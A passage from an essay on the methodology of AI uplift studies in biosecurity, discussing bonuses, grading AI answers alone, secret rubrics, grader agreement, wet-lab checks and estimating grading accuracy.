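McCaslin and colleagues recommend performance bonuses, because real attackers may be highly motivated, but warn that bonuses may also tempt participants to break the rules. Their guidance is based largely on interviews, which can't measure the size of either effect. An experiment could do so by offering bonuses to a random half of the participants and comparing their effort, results and rule-breaking with those of the other half.

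Removing bonuses does not remove the temptation to rely on AI. The main Trio study paid a flat $150 and told participants to finish as fast as they could. If the pilots did the same, people who used AI got the same money for less work. What a bonus rewards probably matters too. A bonus for a high rubric score encourages whatever raises the score, while a bonus for a working laboratory product is harder to earn without the skill.

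### What each remedy would catch

Researchers can give the AI the same assignment, submit its unedited answer to the same graders and compare the marks. If the AI alone does as well as people using it, researchers shouldn't credit those people with much ability of their own. In the computer-based study, AI models alone scored 60.5% on a set of practical biology questions, and people using AI scored 42.2%. On a test about human pathogens, both scored about 41%. This comparison can't show whether the AI's answer would work in practice, so a high mark for the AI alone could mean that the grading is too easy or that the model is dangerous.

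The comparison also has to be fair. On the study's long virology task, people using AI beat the average score of the AI models alone. That gap may overstate what the people contributed, because two of the four models refused most or all of the questions and the researchers counted each refusal as zero. The models also had to find the scientific paper that participants were given, and they faced three extra marking criteria in the final section.

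Keeping the rubric secret stops participants from writing to the marking scheme. This probably achieves little in a study where each person writes one plan and never sees a mark. It matters more if a company reuses the same rubric for every new model, because a published rubric could end up in a model's training data. Secrecy does nothing about text that appeals to graders in general. It can also make capable people fail, because even an expert can lose marks for leaving out something the instructions didn't require. A secret rubric is also harder for outsiders to criticise. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies show dangerous details to an independent body, which then vouches for them publicly, and this could work for rubrics too.

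To limit the effect of polished writing, researchers could put every plan into the same format and a similar length before grading it, without correcting errors. Reporting how well graders agree, as McCaslin and colleagues also recommend, catches careless or erratic marking but not a shared bias, because two graders who are equally impressed by length will agree.

Asking participants to explain their plan would expose someone who had pasted it together without reading it. The Trio quiz did roughly this, and it distinguished between people whose programs looked alike. But a person who can't explain a step may still be able to do it by asking the AI when they reach it. In a misuse study, it would be better to ask participants what they would do if a particular step failed, and to let them use the AI while they answer. Just asking whether they are confident would not help much, because in the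 computer-based study, participants with AI who said they were 100% confident scored only about 45%.

Having participants carry out a harmless version of their plan catches more, because it tests the person, the AI and the plan together. The check still has to measure the right thing. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend objective measures, such as the density of a bacterial culture, over an observer's opinion. Their pilot used such a measure at one step, but that did not prevent the two unconfirmed passes.

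If enough people both write a plan and try it, researchers can estimate s and f directly. Suppose 40 people with AI do this and eight succeed in the laboratory. Seven of those eight had received a passing grade for their plan, as had eight of the 32 who failed. That gives s = 88% and f = 25%. But with so few people, f could plausibly be from about 13% to 42%, and s is even less certain. The researchers would need a separate estimate for the group without AI, since AI may change f.

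Only nine of the 153 people in the eight-week trial completed all three core tasks, which is far too few to show how often capable people get good grades. Growing cells would be a better task to use, because 95 people succeeded and 58 did not. A failed experiment also doesn't prove that the plan was bad, because one participant can contaminate a shared workspace and ruin the next person's samples, as McCaslin and colleagues point out. Researchers should therefore let people try more than once and compare each plan's grade with how often the plan works.
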